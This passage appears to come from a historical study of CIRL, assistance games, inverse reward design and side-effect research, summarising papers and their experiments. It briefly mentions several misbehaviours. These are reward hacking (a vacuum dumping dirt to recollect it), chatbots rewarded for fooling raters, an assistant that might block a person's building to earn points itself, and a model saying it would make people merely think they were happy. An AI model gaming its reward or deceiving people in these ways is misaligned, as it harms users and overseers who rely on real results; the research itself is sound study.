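Games in which players see different things are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen. The time needed to solve the general problem can grow doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that CIRL is easier, using a result that Ashutosh Nayyar and two other control theorists had published in 2013. The two players are replaced by a hypothetical coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person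 a rule for what to do under each possible θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker cannot see part of the state.

This POMDP has |S| × |Θ| states, so a game with 100 world states and 5 reward parameters has 500. It also follows that the robot can play optimally while tracking only the present state and its current probabilities for θ. POMDPs are still hard to solve, and this one has a very large set of actions because the coordinator chooses among whole rules.

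### Paperclips and staples

In apprenticeship learning, a person demonstrates a task and the robot then does it alone. Written as a CIRL game, this has a learning phase and a deployment phase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in the deployment phase, when the robot can learn nothing more, it should act on the average θ under its beliefs. If the person demonstrates as an expert would with no robot around, the robot's best response is to run IRL on the demonstration and then act on the resulting average θ. IRL is therefore the robot's side of one particular way of playing the game. The researchers also proved that in some games, a person facing a robot that runs IRL does better if she departs from the expert demonstration.

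The proof uses an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples.

| What she makes | Worth | What the robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
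| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

An expert working alone makes two staples. The robot can conclude from this only that θ is below 0.5, so it acts as if θ were 0.25 and makes only staples. If the person instead makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn but shows the robot that she has almost no preference, which gains her 4.10 on its turn. If she prefers staples, making one of each is better for her when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92. So she should make one of each for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert working alone does so only at exactly 0.5.

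The gain is small when averaged over all values of θ. The expert's demonstrations lead to a total of 69 and the better ones to about 69.3, because most people in the example have a clear preference and two items of one kind express it well. The theorem shows that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but not how much worse they usually are.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulated navigation on a grid. The person steers the robot for the first half of the time, and the robot then starts from a random place and moves by itself. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centered on a known point of the grid, and they drew 500 sets of weights at random. An expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and not much else. The alternative was a path chosen to maximize

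reward along the path − η × (difference in features)².

The difference is between this path's features and those the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true θ. The constant η sets how much reward the person will give up to teach the robot. In the paper's illustration, such a path visits both rewarding areas.

The instructive paths did better on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate (p < 0.0001). But no people took part, and only the demonstrations changed between conditions; the robot ran Ziebart's maximum entropy IRL in both. The experiment is therefore stronger support for changing how robots are taught than how they are built. The paper's practical lesson is also for robotics, where designers should expect experienced users to teach rather than simply perform the task, and where systems often fail when users break their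 designers' assumptions.

### Where the parts came from

Most of CIRL's ingredients existed already. The robot's inference is IRL, and the reduction comes from control theory. The instructive demonstration resembles legible motion with the roles exchanged, since the person exaggerates her movements so that the robot can read them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this resemblance to Dragan and Srinivasa's work. In 2012, Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes had studied how a teacher should choose situations for demonstrating a reward function.

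Alan Fern and colleagues came closest in 2014, when they published a model of an assistant that helps a person reach a goal it can't see. The assistant already serves her goal instead of adopting it as its own, so the answer to the coffee problem was not new either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this model a special case of their own and said the difference was how each model treats the person. Fern's model treats her as part of the environment, so the assistant predicts her behavior but she can't have an incentive to teach it. In CIRL she is a player who can have that incentive, and she chooses her actions with the robot's learning in mind.

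If every mention of advanced AI were deleted from the CIRL paper, its definition and theorems would still interest anyone who trains robots by demonstration, which favors the reframing view. The introduction opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine that people can't effectively interfere with, and it also cites Bostrom, but the proofs don't depend on either reference.

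The alignment question affected the model's assumptions more than its mathematics. The paper compares CIRL with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer tries to design incentives for an employee who has her own interests. The paper argues that a machine has no such interests, so misalignment arises entirely because the machine doesn't know what the principal wants. A roboticist fitting a reward function to demonstrations doesn't need to take a position on this claim. The same assumption made the off-switch game possible, but Dragan later found it inadequate for systems that know what people want and pursue something else.

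Hadfield-Menell gave another reason for making the person a player on the AXRP podcast. People who specify goals for increasingly advanced systems will adapt their actions to what the system will do later, and they can think through only a limited number of situations in advance. He thought the idea of these limits on communication could not have passed peer review in 2015, and the published paper covers only demonstrations.

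The model also gave alignment researchers a common notation. In the December 2018 survey *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll recast IRL, learning from comparisons, imitation and even debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, as CIRL games with different rules. This supports Russell's claim that CIRL made alignment easier to discuss. But a model flexible enough to describe all these methods doesn't help researchers choose among them.

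### Robots that expect a lesson

An optimal pair of policies assumes that both players are perfectly rational and agree on a plan before the person sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that nobody can program both players this way. Without an agreement, the robot must guess what the person intends her actions to convey, and she must guess how the robot will interpret them. Neither chain of guesses has a natural end.

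Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, found a way out in cognitive science. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Tom Griffiths, one of the center's founding investigators, had modeled how human teachers and learners manage. The teacher picks examples that should lead the learner to the right answer, the learner interprets them as examples picked for that purpose, and the model looks for a pair of habits that fit each other. The person in the robot paper differs from Shafto's teacher in one way: she wants dinner, not a well-informed robot, so she teaches only as far as this helps with dinner. She chooses each action with a probability proportional to

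exp(beta × Q).

This is the noisily rational model again, but Q is now the total reward the pair can expect after that action, given the true θ and what the robot currently believes. It therefore includes the benefit of what the robot will learn. The robot uses the same formula to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Because Q and the robot's update depend on each other, Fisac and colleagues solved for both together, working backward from the final step.

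Their example is a kitchen in which a person wants soup and the robot thinks she wants salad. She waits for one turn instead of adding spinach. A robot running standard IRL still gets the recipe wrong. A robot that expects to be taught reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so she must want soup. With four possible recipes, the pair succeeded this often:

| How reliably the person chooses | Standard IRL | CIRL |
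|---|---|---|
| beta = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| beta = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| beta = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Fisac and colleagues wrote that they had shown value alignment to be possible in practice as well as in theory. That goes too far, because each of these figures comes from a model person who behaves exactly as her robot expects. They were more careful about conventions. If a person can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object, blue for blue is the obvious code, but blue for red works equally well if the person and the robot both use it. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either code, and they suggested that robots would need to share people's sense of which convention is obvious.

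The paper presents its short-term and long-term motives as inseparable. Workplace robots must judge what their users want, advanced AI must assimilate human values, and progress on the first should help with the second. Its technical sources are a 1959 choice rule from psychology, Shafto's model, and game theory. The paper thus took its problem from value alignment and the part of its solution that was new to robotics from cognitive science.

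### Making the game faster to solve

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the coordinator's oversized set of actions. Suppose a kitchen has two ingredients, and each player can prepare either one or do nothing. With six possible recipes, there are 3⁶, or 729, possible rules for choosing the person's action based on the recipe they want. The robot also has three possible actions, so the coordinator has 729 × 3, or 2,187, options at every step.

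Nearly all of those rules are unnecessary. Each plan for the robot already specifies how it would respond to anything the person does. Since the person knows θ, the planner can calculate her best action for each recipe directly and discard every other rule. The number of options falls from |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| to |A^R|, or from 2,187 to 3, and Malik and colleagues proved that the robot's policy remains optimal. The paper's title refers to the Bellman update, the standard step that computes the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it.

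With two recipes, the time to find the exact solution fell from 4.4 seconds to 0.07. With three, it fell from 395 seconds to 0.11, a speed-up of about 3,500 times. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe game in 0.3 seconds. The same change let the planner assume that the person was noisily rational, or that her choices depended in some other way on how good her options were.

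In these solutions people teach without being told to. If the person wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn, because any ingredient might mislead the robot. The person and robot always made the right dish together, while the pair using inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

In a further simulation, Malik and colleagues paired robots trained under four assumptions with four kinds of simulated person. When the person taught, the pair succeeded 94% of the time if she was rational and 91% if she was noisily rational. When she didn't teach, these figures dropped to 70% and 41%. The robot's training mattered much less. Averaged over the four kinds of person, the two CIRL robots succeeded about 77% of the time, and an IRL robot that assumed a rational person came within a percentage point of that.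 The IRL robot that assumed a noisily rational person did worse, at 66%. As in the 2016 navigation experiment, most of the improvement came from the person's teaching, and an ordinary IRL robot could usually benefit from it.

The researchers also ran a pilot study with twelve people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. Each person cooked once with a virtual CIRL robot and once with a virtual IRL robot at each of four settings, which had two, three, four or five recipes. The CIRL robot made the right dish more often overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It was clearly ahead only with five recipes, where each robot had just twelve attempts. Ten of the participants preferred the CIRL robot, and they rated it higher for fluency, trust and capability.

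The experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that would just watch. These labels may have affected both the ratings and how people played. Still, many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible, whichever robot she had. This is some evidence that people teach spontaneously, at least in a game two steps long. Malik and colleagues called the study very preliminary in the main text, but in the appendix that reports it, they claimed strong evidence that CIRL works better in practice.

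### When the person isn't teaching

A robot that expects to be taught may mistake ordinary behavior for a lesson. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrated this with a robot that must learn whether it may walk on the grass. If both the grass and the pavement are allowed, a person who only wants to reach her goal is equally likely to take either, while a person who is teaching always crosses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

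Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits and sees her take the pavement. If it takes her behavior literally, the probability rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds. If it assumes she is teaching, the robot becomes certain. That inference is right if she is teaching but far too strong if she is just walking home.

Milli and Dragan proved that one of these mismatches is never worse than the other. Let H₀ be the literal person and R₀ the robot that responds best to her. Let H₁ be a person who teaches R₀ at least well enough to improve the result, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. If U is the payoff they share, then

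U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first step holds because H₁ improves on H₀ when the robot is R₀, and the second because R₀ is the best response to H₀. So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching but doesn't receive it. This holds for any game with a shared payoff.

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier psychology experiment in which sixty people moved through grids with safe and dangerous colors. Half were told that another person would learn from their path. The robot that expected teaching did worse than the literal one with people who weren't teaching, as the theorem would suggest. It also did slightly, but not significantly, worse with people who were trying to teach. The model of teaching came from current cognitive science and predicted the paths fairly well. They found evidence that the problem came from how much people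 varied, but letting the robot estimate how strongly each person was teaching made no difference. They warned that researchers might avoid the problem of specifying an objective but then face the equally hard problem of specifying a human.

This weakens the case for robots that rely on being taught, though it does not contradict the claim that people can do better than expert demonstrations. The paper suggested making robots easier to teach instead. The warning came from Dragan's group two years after she had coauthored the opposite design, which is a good sign that the group treated CIRL as a hypothesis about people that experiments could overturn.

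Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that equilibria in CIRL should be thought about "carefully." A person with a keyboard could in principle type out her whole reward function in some code and leave the rest to the robot. Such a code carries a great deal of information, but if the robot decodes it wrongly, nothing limits how badly it may act. A demonstration carries less information but is more forgiving of errors, because people usually do something close to what they want and their mistakes tend to be smaller when the stakes are higher. He thought an optimal human-robot pair was most useful as a limit on what the robot could learn. If the robot would remain ignorant of something important even under ideal play, better users won't help, and the designers need another source of information.

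He also agreed that existing work lacked a rigorous account of the source of P₀, the probabilities that both players are supposed to share. For a product with many users, he said, a company could estimate them from data. To study worst cases, researchers should include as wide a range of reward functions as they can. It is worse to leave out the true reward function, as happened with Carey's and Milli's robots, than to assign the wrong probabilities. In practice, this usually means that a feature is missing. Hadfield-Menell's example was Facebook, which measures how much people use the site but not how much they regret it.

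People also don't always know θ. Someone who has never tried tea or coffee may pick the one she will like less, and a robot that takes her first choice as final will keep bringing it. Hadfield-Menell pointed to a later paper from the center, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, in which the person learns her own preferences by trying things and the robot can help her do so. Carroll objected more broadly that CIRL expects a person to estimate what the robot believes and plan around it, which ignores the limits of people's reasoning.

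### Assistance games at scale

For years these criticisms concerned small problems. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, according to Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) in *AssistanceZero*, while their own had more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In their game, a version of the building game Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the players have over 20,000 possible actions. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each mistake.

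A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the rewards and added a training signal for correct blocks, it built only 7% of the house. Their new algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching ahead through possible moves. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts what the finished house looks like and what the person will do next, and the search uses both predictions to choose the assistant's move. This assistant built 27% of the house and cut the simulated person's building actions from about 200 to 158.

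Laidlaw and colleagues also compared models of the person. After five minutes, real players had finished 42% of the house. A model that approximated noisy rationality was a poor match, finishing 96%, and one that purely imitated 18 recorded games finished only 17%. The best model, which imitated people but also looked ahead for reward, finished 44%, and they used it to train the final assistant.

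Real players then built the same house alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with one trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections, as when a player broke one or two wrong blocks and it removed the others.

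The paper presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, which can reward a chatbot for fooling the people who rate it. In the paper's Minecraft game, the score depends on the house actually built, so the assistant gains nothing by deceiving the player. The researchers thought single moves in Minecraft were too hard to rate, so they did not test a full RLHF system. The experiments therefore lack the comparison that matters most for chatbots, and the researchers only sketched a plan for language models.

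Worries about advanced AI appear even in the paper on this building game. Its impact statement cites Bostrom and Russell on controlling superintelligence. According to a footnote, an assistant rewarded only for the blocks it places might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. A games programmer would probably have treated this as a scoring bug, or not noticed it.

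By September 2026, others had applied the framework to language models. One example is *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), by Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, who work mainly in Singapore and have no stated tie to the center. Existing methods for solving assistance games can't handle goals and conversations in ordinary language, so their assistant looks only a step or so ahead. It lists possible readings of a request, estimates how much better it could act if the user answered a question, and asks only if that improvement is worth the trouble to the user.

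For example, suppose a request has two equally likely readings, the right result is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and answering a question takes the user 0.1 in effort. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average and asking first is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong result with the same 0.1 in effort, acting at once is worth (1 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95, so the assistant should act without asking.

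On a benchmark of household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. But other language models simulated the users, so real people may answer less helpfully.

Both systems scale up by fixing a model of the person in advance and finding the assistant that works best with her. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their model partly on games with a human helper, so it may reflect some of the ways people accommodate an assistant. But the person no longer chooses her actions to influence what the assistant will learn. She is again treated as part of the environment, as she was in Fern's 2014 work, and the feature that CIRL's inventors considered crucial is largely missing from the versions that work on bigger problems. The assistant is still unsure of the goal and scored on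 the real one, which is the part the alignment argument depends on most.

Russell and four colleagues have meanwhile returned to the game with two real players. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), they let the person's preference change from round to round, as long as the sequence doesn't depend on how the players act. Even with 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. Their algorithms run in a reasonable time without searching through them all. Over many rounds, the players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

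The assistant can use any of a broad class of standard learning methods, but in each round the person has to run an algorithm on all her past preferences, work out a good joint policy for herself and the assistant, and follow her half of it until the assistant catches up. This solves, with a guarantee, the coordination problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for future work in 2016, but only for people who can do that calculation.

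## Whether worries about wrong objectives produced methods robots could use

In CIRL, the robot starts without knowing the reward function and learns about it from a person. Most robots start with a reward function written by an engineer, which may be incomplete. From 2017 on, members of the center proposed several methods for these robots. These methods are the best test of whether the alignment literature gave roboticists anything they could use.

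The vocabulary came from AI safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues described negative side effects, which occur when a designer leaves something that matters out of the objective, such as a vase in a robot's path to the door, and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task, such as a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt so it can collect it again. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex.

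Roboticists had already met the problem in particular cases. In 2011, J. Mainprice and colleagues published a motion planner designed to take account of nearby people. Dragan, who spent one day a week at the self-driving car company Waymo for six years, recalled worrying there about how to define passenger comfort, or when a car may cross a double line. AI researchers had met a general version decades earlier, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called the frame problem. A formal description of an action has to state what stays the same as well as what changes.

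The Berkeley methods were meant for cases where a robot's objective left out something that nobody had thought of. Once an engineer has thought of a factor such as passenger comfort, she can add a term for it.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward function that favors short routes and keeps the robot off the grass where possible. The robot then reaches terrain she never considered, which is lava in the paper's example. Her reward function gives lava no penalty, or an arbitrary one, so the robot may drive straight into it.

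The engineer had only maps without lava in mind when she wrote the reward function. It is therefore good evidence of what she wants on dirt and grass, and no evidence at all of what she wants on lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the function she wrote the proxy and assumed that she chooses it in a noisily rational way:

P(proxy | w) is proportional to exp(beta × w · φ(proxy)).

Here w holds the weights she really cares about, and φ(proxy) lists the average features of the paths that the proxy would produce in the training environment. Beta measures how good she is at writing reward functions. A proxy is likely, in other words, if it leads to behavior she would like on the maps she had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

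P(w | proxy) is proportional to P(w) × exp(beta × w · φ(proxy)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up exp(beta × w · φ) over every proxy she could have written.

Suppose she could have written only two proxies, one that sends the robot around the lawn and one that sends it across. Going around is worth 2 points more than crossing if she cares about the grass and 2 points less if she doesn't, and beta is 1. She writes the first proxy with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, if she cares about the grass, and 0.12 if she doesn't. A robot that started with even odds and sees the first proxy is now 88% sure that she cares. The map has no lava, so her feelings about lava don't affect the value of either path, and the robot's beliefs about them stay the same.

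The robot then has to act on that uncertainty. Suppose a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and driving around it loses 4 points. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximizes its average reward drives in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a set of possible weights from its beliefs and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward under those weights. In the worst case, crossing the lava scores −10 and going around scores −4, so the robot goes around.

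Z(w) takes the most computation. For each proxy in the sum, the computer must solve a whole planning problem to work out how the robot would behave under that proxy, and there may be infinitely many proxies. One shortcut is to sum over a random sample, but a sample of 1,000 still requires 1,000 plans. The other shortcut replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over paths. The robot plans a path with the proxy on the training map, treats that path as if the engineer had demonstrated it beta times, and runs Ziebart's maximum entropy IRL on these imaginary demonstrations.

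This second shortcut is a good argument for the reframing view because it reduces the new problem to a method from 2008. The question also had a precedent in 2010, when Satinder Singh and colleagues formalized the problem of designing a reward function and found that an agent with limited abilities may do better with a reward that differs from the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered the limitations of the designer instead of the agent.

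Still, IRL researchers had inferred rewards from what people do, and inference seems unnecessary once an engineer has written down a reward function. Researchers had to distrust written objectives before they would treat the function itself as one more piece of behavior. Dragan had given a roboticist's version of that distrust a few months earlier in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017). She wrote that people "are terrible at specifying what we want" and proposed that robots be uncertain about their objectives. Her examples of how to learn those objectives included her own work on teleoperation.

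### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared robots that used the method with one that took the proxy reward literally, and measured the share of runs in which each robot touched lava.

In the easier tests, the robot could recognize each terrain, including lava. One tested for side effects, with an arbitrary proxy weight on lava. The other tested for reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every square during training, but in the test some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot could head for such a square if it was closer than the real target. The robot using inverse reward design accounted for the fact that the engineer might just as well have put her weights on the other sensor,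 so it went to a target that both sensors recognized. It reliably avoided both side effects and reward hacking.

In the harder tests, the robot had no label marking lava as a separate category. Each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The simulated engineer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one version, she fitted a reward directly to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of these three terrains. The method worked about as well in that version as in the easier tests, because many reward functions fit the three known terrains equally well but assign different values to lava.

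In the other version, a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, and the engineer put her rewards on those labels. All the robots did worse, the literal robot because the program had a fair chance of labeling at least one square of lava as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because the paths it worked from depended on the labels, which made it harder to find a weighted sum of the raw numbers that would explain those paths. The method also had to work out how uncertain that sum was. This result is the more worrying one because many real robots also classify their sensor data before planning.

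No person wrote these proxies. In the paper, "robot" means any artificial agent. The measure counted only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score.

### The price of caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot planning for the worst avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the unfamiliar square in the earlier example holds a pot of gold worth 10 points, the cautious robot still drives around it and scores 14 points less than if it had crossed.

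How much this matters depends on how often the robot encounters something new. If each square has an independent 5% chance of being unfamiliar, about 36% of 20-square routes contain nothing new. If the chance is 20%, about 1% do. Streets and homes differ from any test site in many small ways, most of them harmless, and a robot that treated each difference as possible lava would take long detours or stop.

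A robot that plans for the worst case might not even set out. Such planning requires a reference point, because shifting the zero of the scale can change which option looks worst. One reference point that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered was the robot's starting position, with its value fixed at zero. A very uncertain robot then tries to stay where it is, which they counted as an advantage. Staying put is sensible at the edge of a lava field, but a delivery company would consider the robot broken.

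They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would solve the problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea and kept the same assumption about how designers choose proxies. Another follow-up dropped the caution and used the inference to make reward functions easier to write.

### One room at a time

Engineers usually tune one reward function until it works in every training environment. A change that fixes the robot's behavior in one room often spoils it in another, so they go back and forth. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment. A computer then looks for the true reward that best explains all of them:

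P(w | all proxies) is proportional to P(w) × P(proxy 1 | w, room 1) × P(proxy 2 | w, room 2) × ...

Each factor is the formula from inverse reward design, applied to one room. Suppose a robot arm takes the right path in one room if its penalty for nearing a vase is between 2 and 10, and in another if the penalty is between 1 and 4. The designer settles on 8 in the first room and 1 in the second, because each produces the right path. Their average, 4.5, fails in the second room. The computer instead infers the penalty from the paths, and only penalties from 2 to 4 make both paths the best available. The robot then plans with the average of the weights that remain possible. Ratner and colleagues noted that this ignores the remaining uncertainty, which the cautious planner had been designed to take into account.

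They tested the method with participants recruited online. Thirty used sliders to set rewards for five grid worlds, and sixty did so for a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone used both methods. Across the two studies, designing for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The resulting robot also had 69.8% less regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible behavior, in new environments.

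The researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single reward functions that participants had tuned for all the grid worlds at once. This lowered the regret too, though separate design still did better (p < 0.001). Unlike in Lavaland, people had written the reward functions being corrected.

The benefit depended on the task. In follow-up studies that varied the difficulty and number of environments, the average savings fell to 25.7% of the time and 43.6% of the regret. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Separate design helped most when each environment contained some of the relevant features but not all, because the designer then had fewer trade-offs to consider at once. The researchers also showed participants the path to copy, whereas an engineer has to decide for herself what good behavior looks like. If she forgets to account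 for the vase in every room, the combined reward function will omit it too.

Any engineer who tunes robots could want this tool, whatever she thinks of advanced AI. But it depends on a formula that researchers devised because they distrusted written objectives. This is the clearest case in which the center's concerns led to a tool that made an ordinary robotics job easier, at least in simulation.

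*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) returned to involving the designer. Before the robot goes into use, the system looks for situations in which the current reward function is likely to fail and shows them to her. It keeps a set of guesses about the true reward and picks the environment where her revision should narrow them down most. She revises the reward function to suit either that environment alone or the earlier ones as well, and the system searches again.

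He and Dragan tested this on a simplified car that had to merge into the leftmost lane, first with simulated designers and then with robotics experts. The car's behavior on new roads improved faster with the system's choices than without them. Unlike other researchers' earlier programs that search for dangerous driving situations, the system doesn't need someone to define a failure, such as a collision, in advance. It does need a simulator that covers the situations the car will meet, and He and Dragan admitted that the method required more work before anyone could use it in real systems.

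*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), written outside the group, lists inverse reward design among the ways to reduce reward hacking. This shows that researchers in a neighboring field knew of the method, but not that anyone was using it on a working robot.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

A robot could be less cautious if it knew which side effects people mind. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, pointed out that it can learn some of this from the state of its surroundings when it arrives. For example, a household robot might be told to go to a purple door, but not to avoid breaking a vase on the way. If people have been walking through the room for some time and the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that they have probably been taking care not to break it.

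To turn this into a calculation, the robot considers everything a person might have done before it arrived. The probability of finding the room in state s, if her reward weights are θ, is

P(s | θ) = the sum of P(path | θ) over all past paths that end in s.

A version of Ziebart's model gives the probability of each path. The algorithm adjusts the reward parameters θ to make the observed state as likely as possible, while accounting for a prior over θ, and adds the resulting reward to the one the robot was given.

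For example, suppose a person who didn't care about the vase would have a 50% chance of breaking it on each trip across the room. The vase would then survive five trips with probability 1/32. If she did care, it would almost certainly survive. A robot that started with even odds and saw the vase intact after five trips would now assign a 97% probability to her caring. If the vase stands in a corner that she never passes, however, it would have survived either way, and the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

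Shah and colleagues compared their method with a robot that follows its orders literally and with two general methods for avoiding side effects. One penalizes any change to the features of the room. The other, relative reachability, penalizes actions that put some states of the world out of reach.

| Test | Orders only | Penalize any change | Relative reachability | Infer from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
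| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train as well | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Use up a battery to keep the train running, as ordered | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| The same, without orders about the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
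| Avoid a vase far from the person's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy train example, a simple penalty on all change leads the robot to break the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery tests, both penalties treat a useful action as damage, which is another way a robot can end up doing too little.

Shah and colleagues designed these small worlds to display the method's properties, so its results in the table are weak evidence of how often it would succeed elsewhere. Some of its successes also rested on odd inferences. In the battery tests, the robot found the train running and one battery gone, and inferred in part that the owner disliked batteries. The far-away vase is the corner vase from the example above, and the method does avoid it if the robot doesn't know where the person started, because some of the paths the robot then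 considers would have gone through the vase.

The robot must also assume how long the person has been acting. If it overestimates the time, it becomes more confident about what to leave alone, because the vase has survived longer. But it may also conclude that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps doesn't much want apples. Some things people value also exist without any human effort. The air contains oxygen despite what people do, so this reasoning would never lead a machine to protect the oxygen. Shah and colleagues thought this limitation mattered little for household robots but might matter for more capable systems.

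That remark is one of the few in the paper that concern more than household robots. Shah and colleagues presented the work as a way to infer what the frame problem requires people to spell out. This connects a recent worry in AI safety with one of the oldest problems in AI. They solved their examples with a robotics method.

The method also required a complete model of how the world works and a list of the features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the listed features with learned ones and trained neural networks to run events backward from the observed state. In one test, the program learned to balance a simulated two-legged runner on its front leg fairly well from a single snapshot of the runner in that position.

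Its other results were mixed. When the task was to run backward, a program trained on the true reward scored about 13,400. With ten snapshots, the new method scored about 7,900, while a much simpler one, which just rewarded states that resembled the snapshots, scored about 12,800. Lindner and colleagues found the backward models hard to train. They also concentrated on copying skills and postponed studying side effects in these larger simulations, although side effects were the problem that had motivated the method.

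Meanwhile, psychologists were studying how people infer what others did and wanted from the physical traces left behind. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) cites that research alongside Lindner and colleagues' paper. The citation suggests that the idea interested people who study human reasoning, but it is not evidence that roboticists had adopted it.

### Robots that already know about vases

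Language models have since changed which part of the problem is hard. All these methods assume a robot that starts without common sense. The Lavaland robot has no information about whether lava is good or bad, and Shah's robot has none about vases until it has simulated someone walking past one. In her 2024 talk, Dragan described Shah's research as work on her house-of-cards problem, which she thought the common sense of models such as Google's Gemini had largely removed. A robot that can consult such a model could avoid the far-away vase without evidence from anyone's path. It could also recognize the pot of gold, giving it less reason to avoid everything unfamiliar.

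But a robot needs answers it can rely on. Dragan described asking a model whether it would make people merely think they were happy if improving their lives was too hard. The answer was no when she also asked for an explanation, but yes when she asked only for yes or no. She thought that asking the model was a promising approach but still needed work.

General knowledge also can't settle what a particular person wants. Even the 2026 assistant by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, which could ask questions, missed many of its simulated users' preferences. A robot in someone's home can still infer some preferences from the state of the room. Jeon and colleagues gave the example of a carpet that nobody has stepped on, although it lies on a convenient route. A robot that knows carpets are for walking on might start out only 5% sure that this one is off limits. If the owner has made eight trips, and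 on each would have had a 50% chance of crossing the carpet if it were not off limits, the lack of marks multiplies the odds that it is off limits by 2⁸, or 256. The robot should then be 93% sure that it ought to go around.

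## Whether the center changed what its researchers worked on

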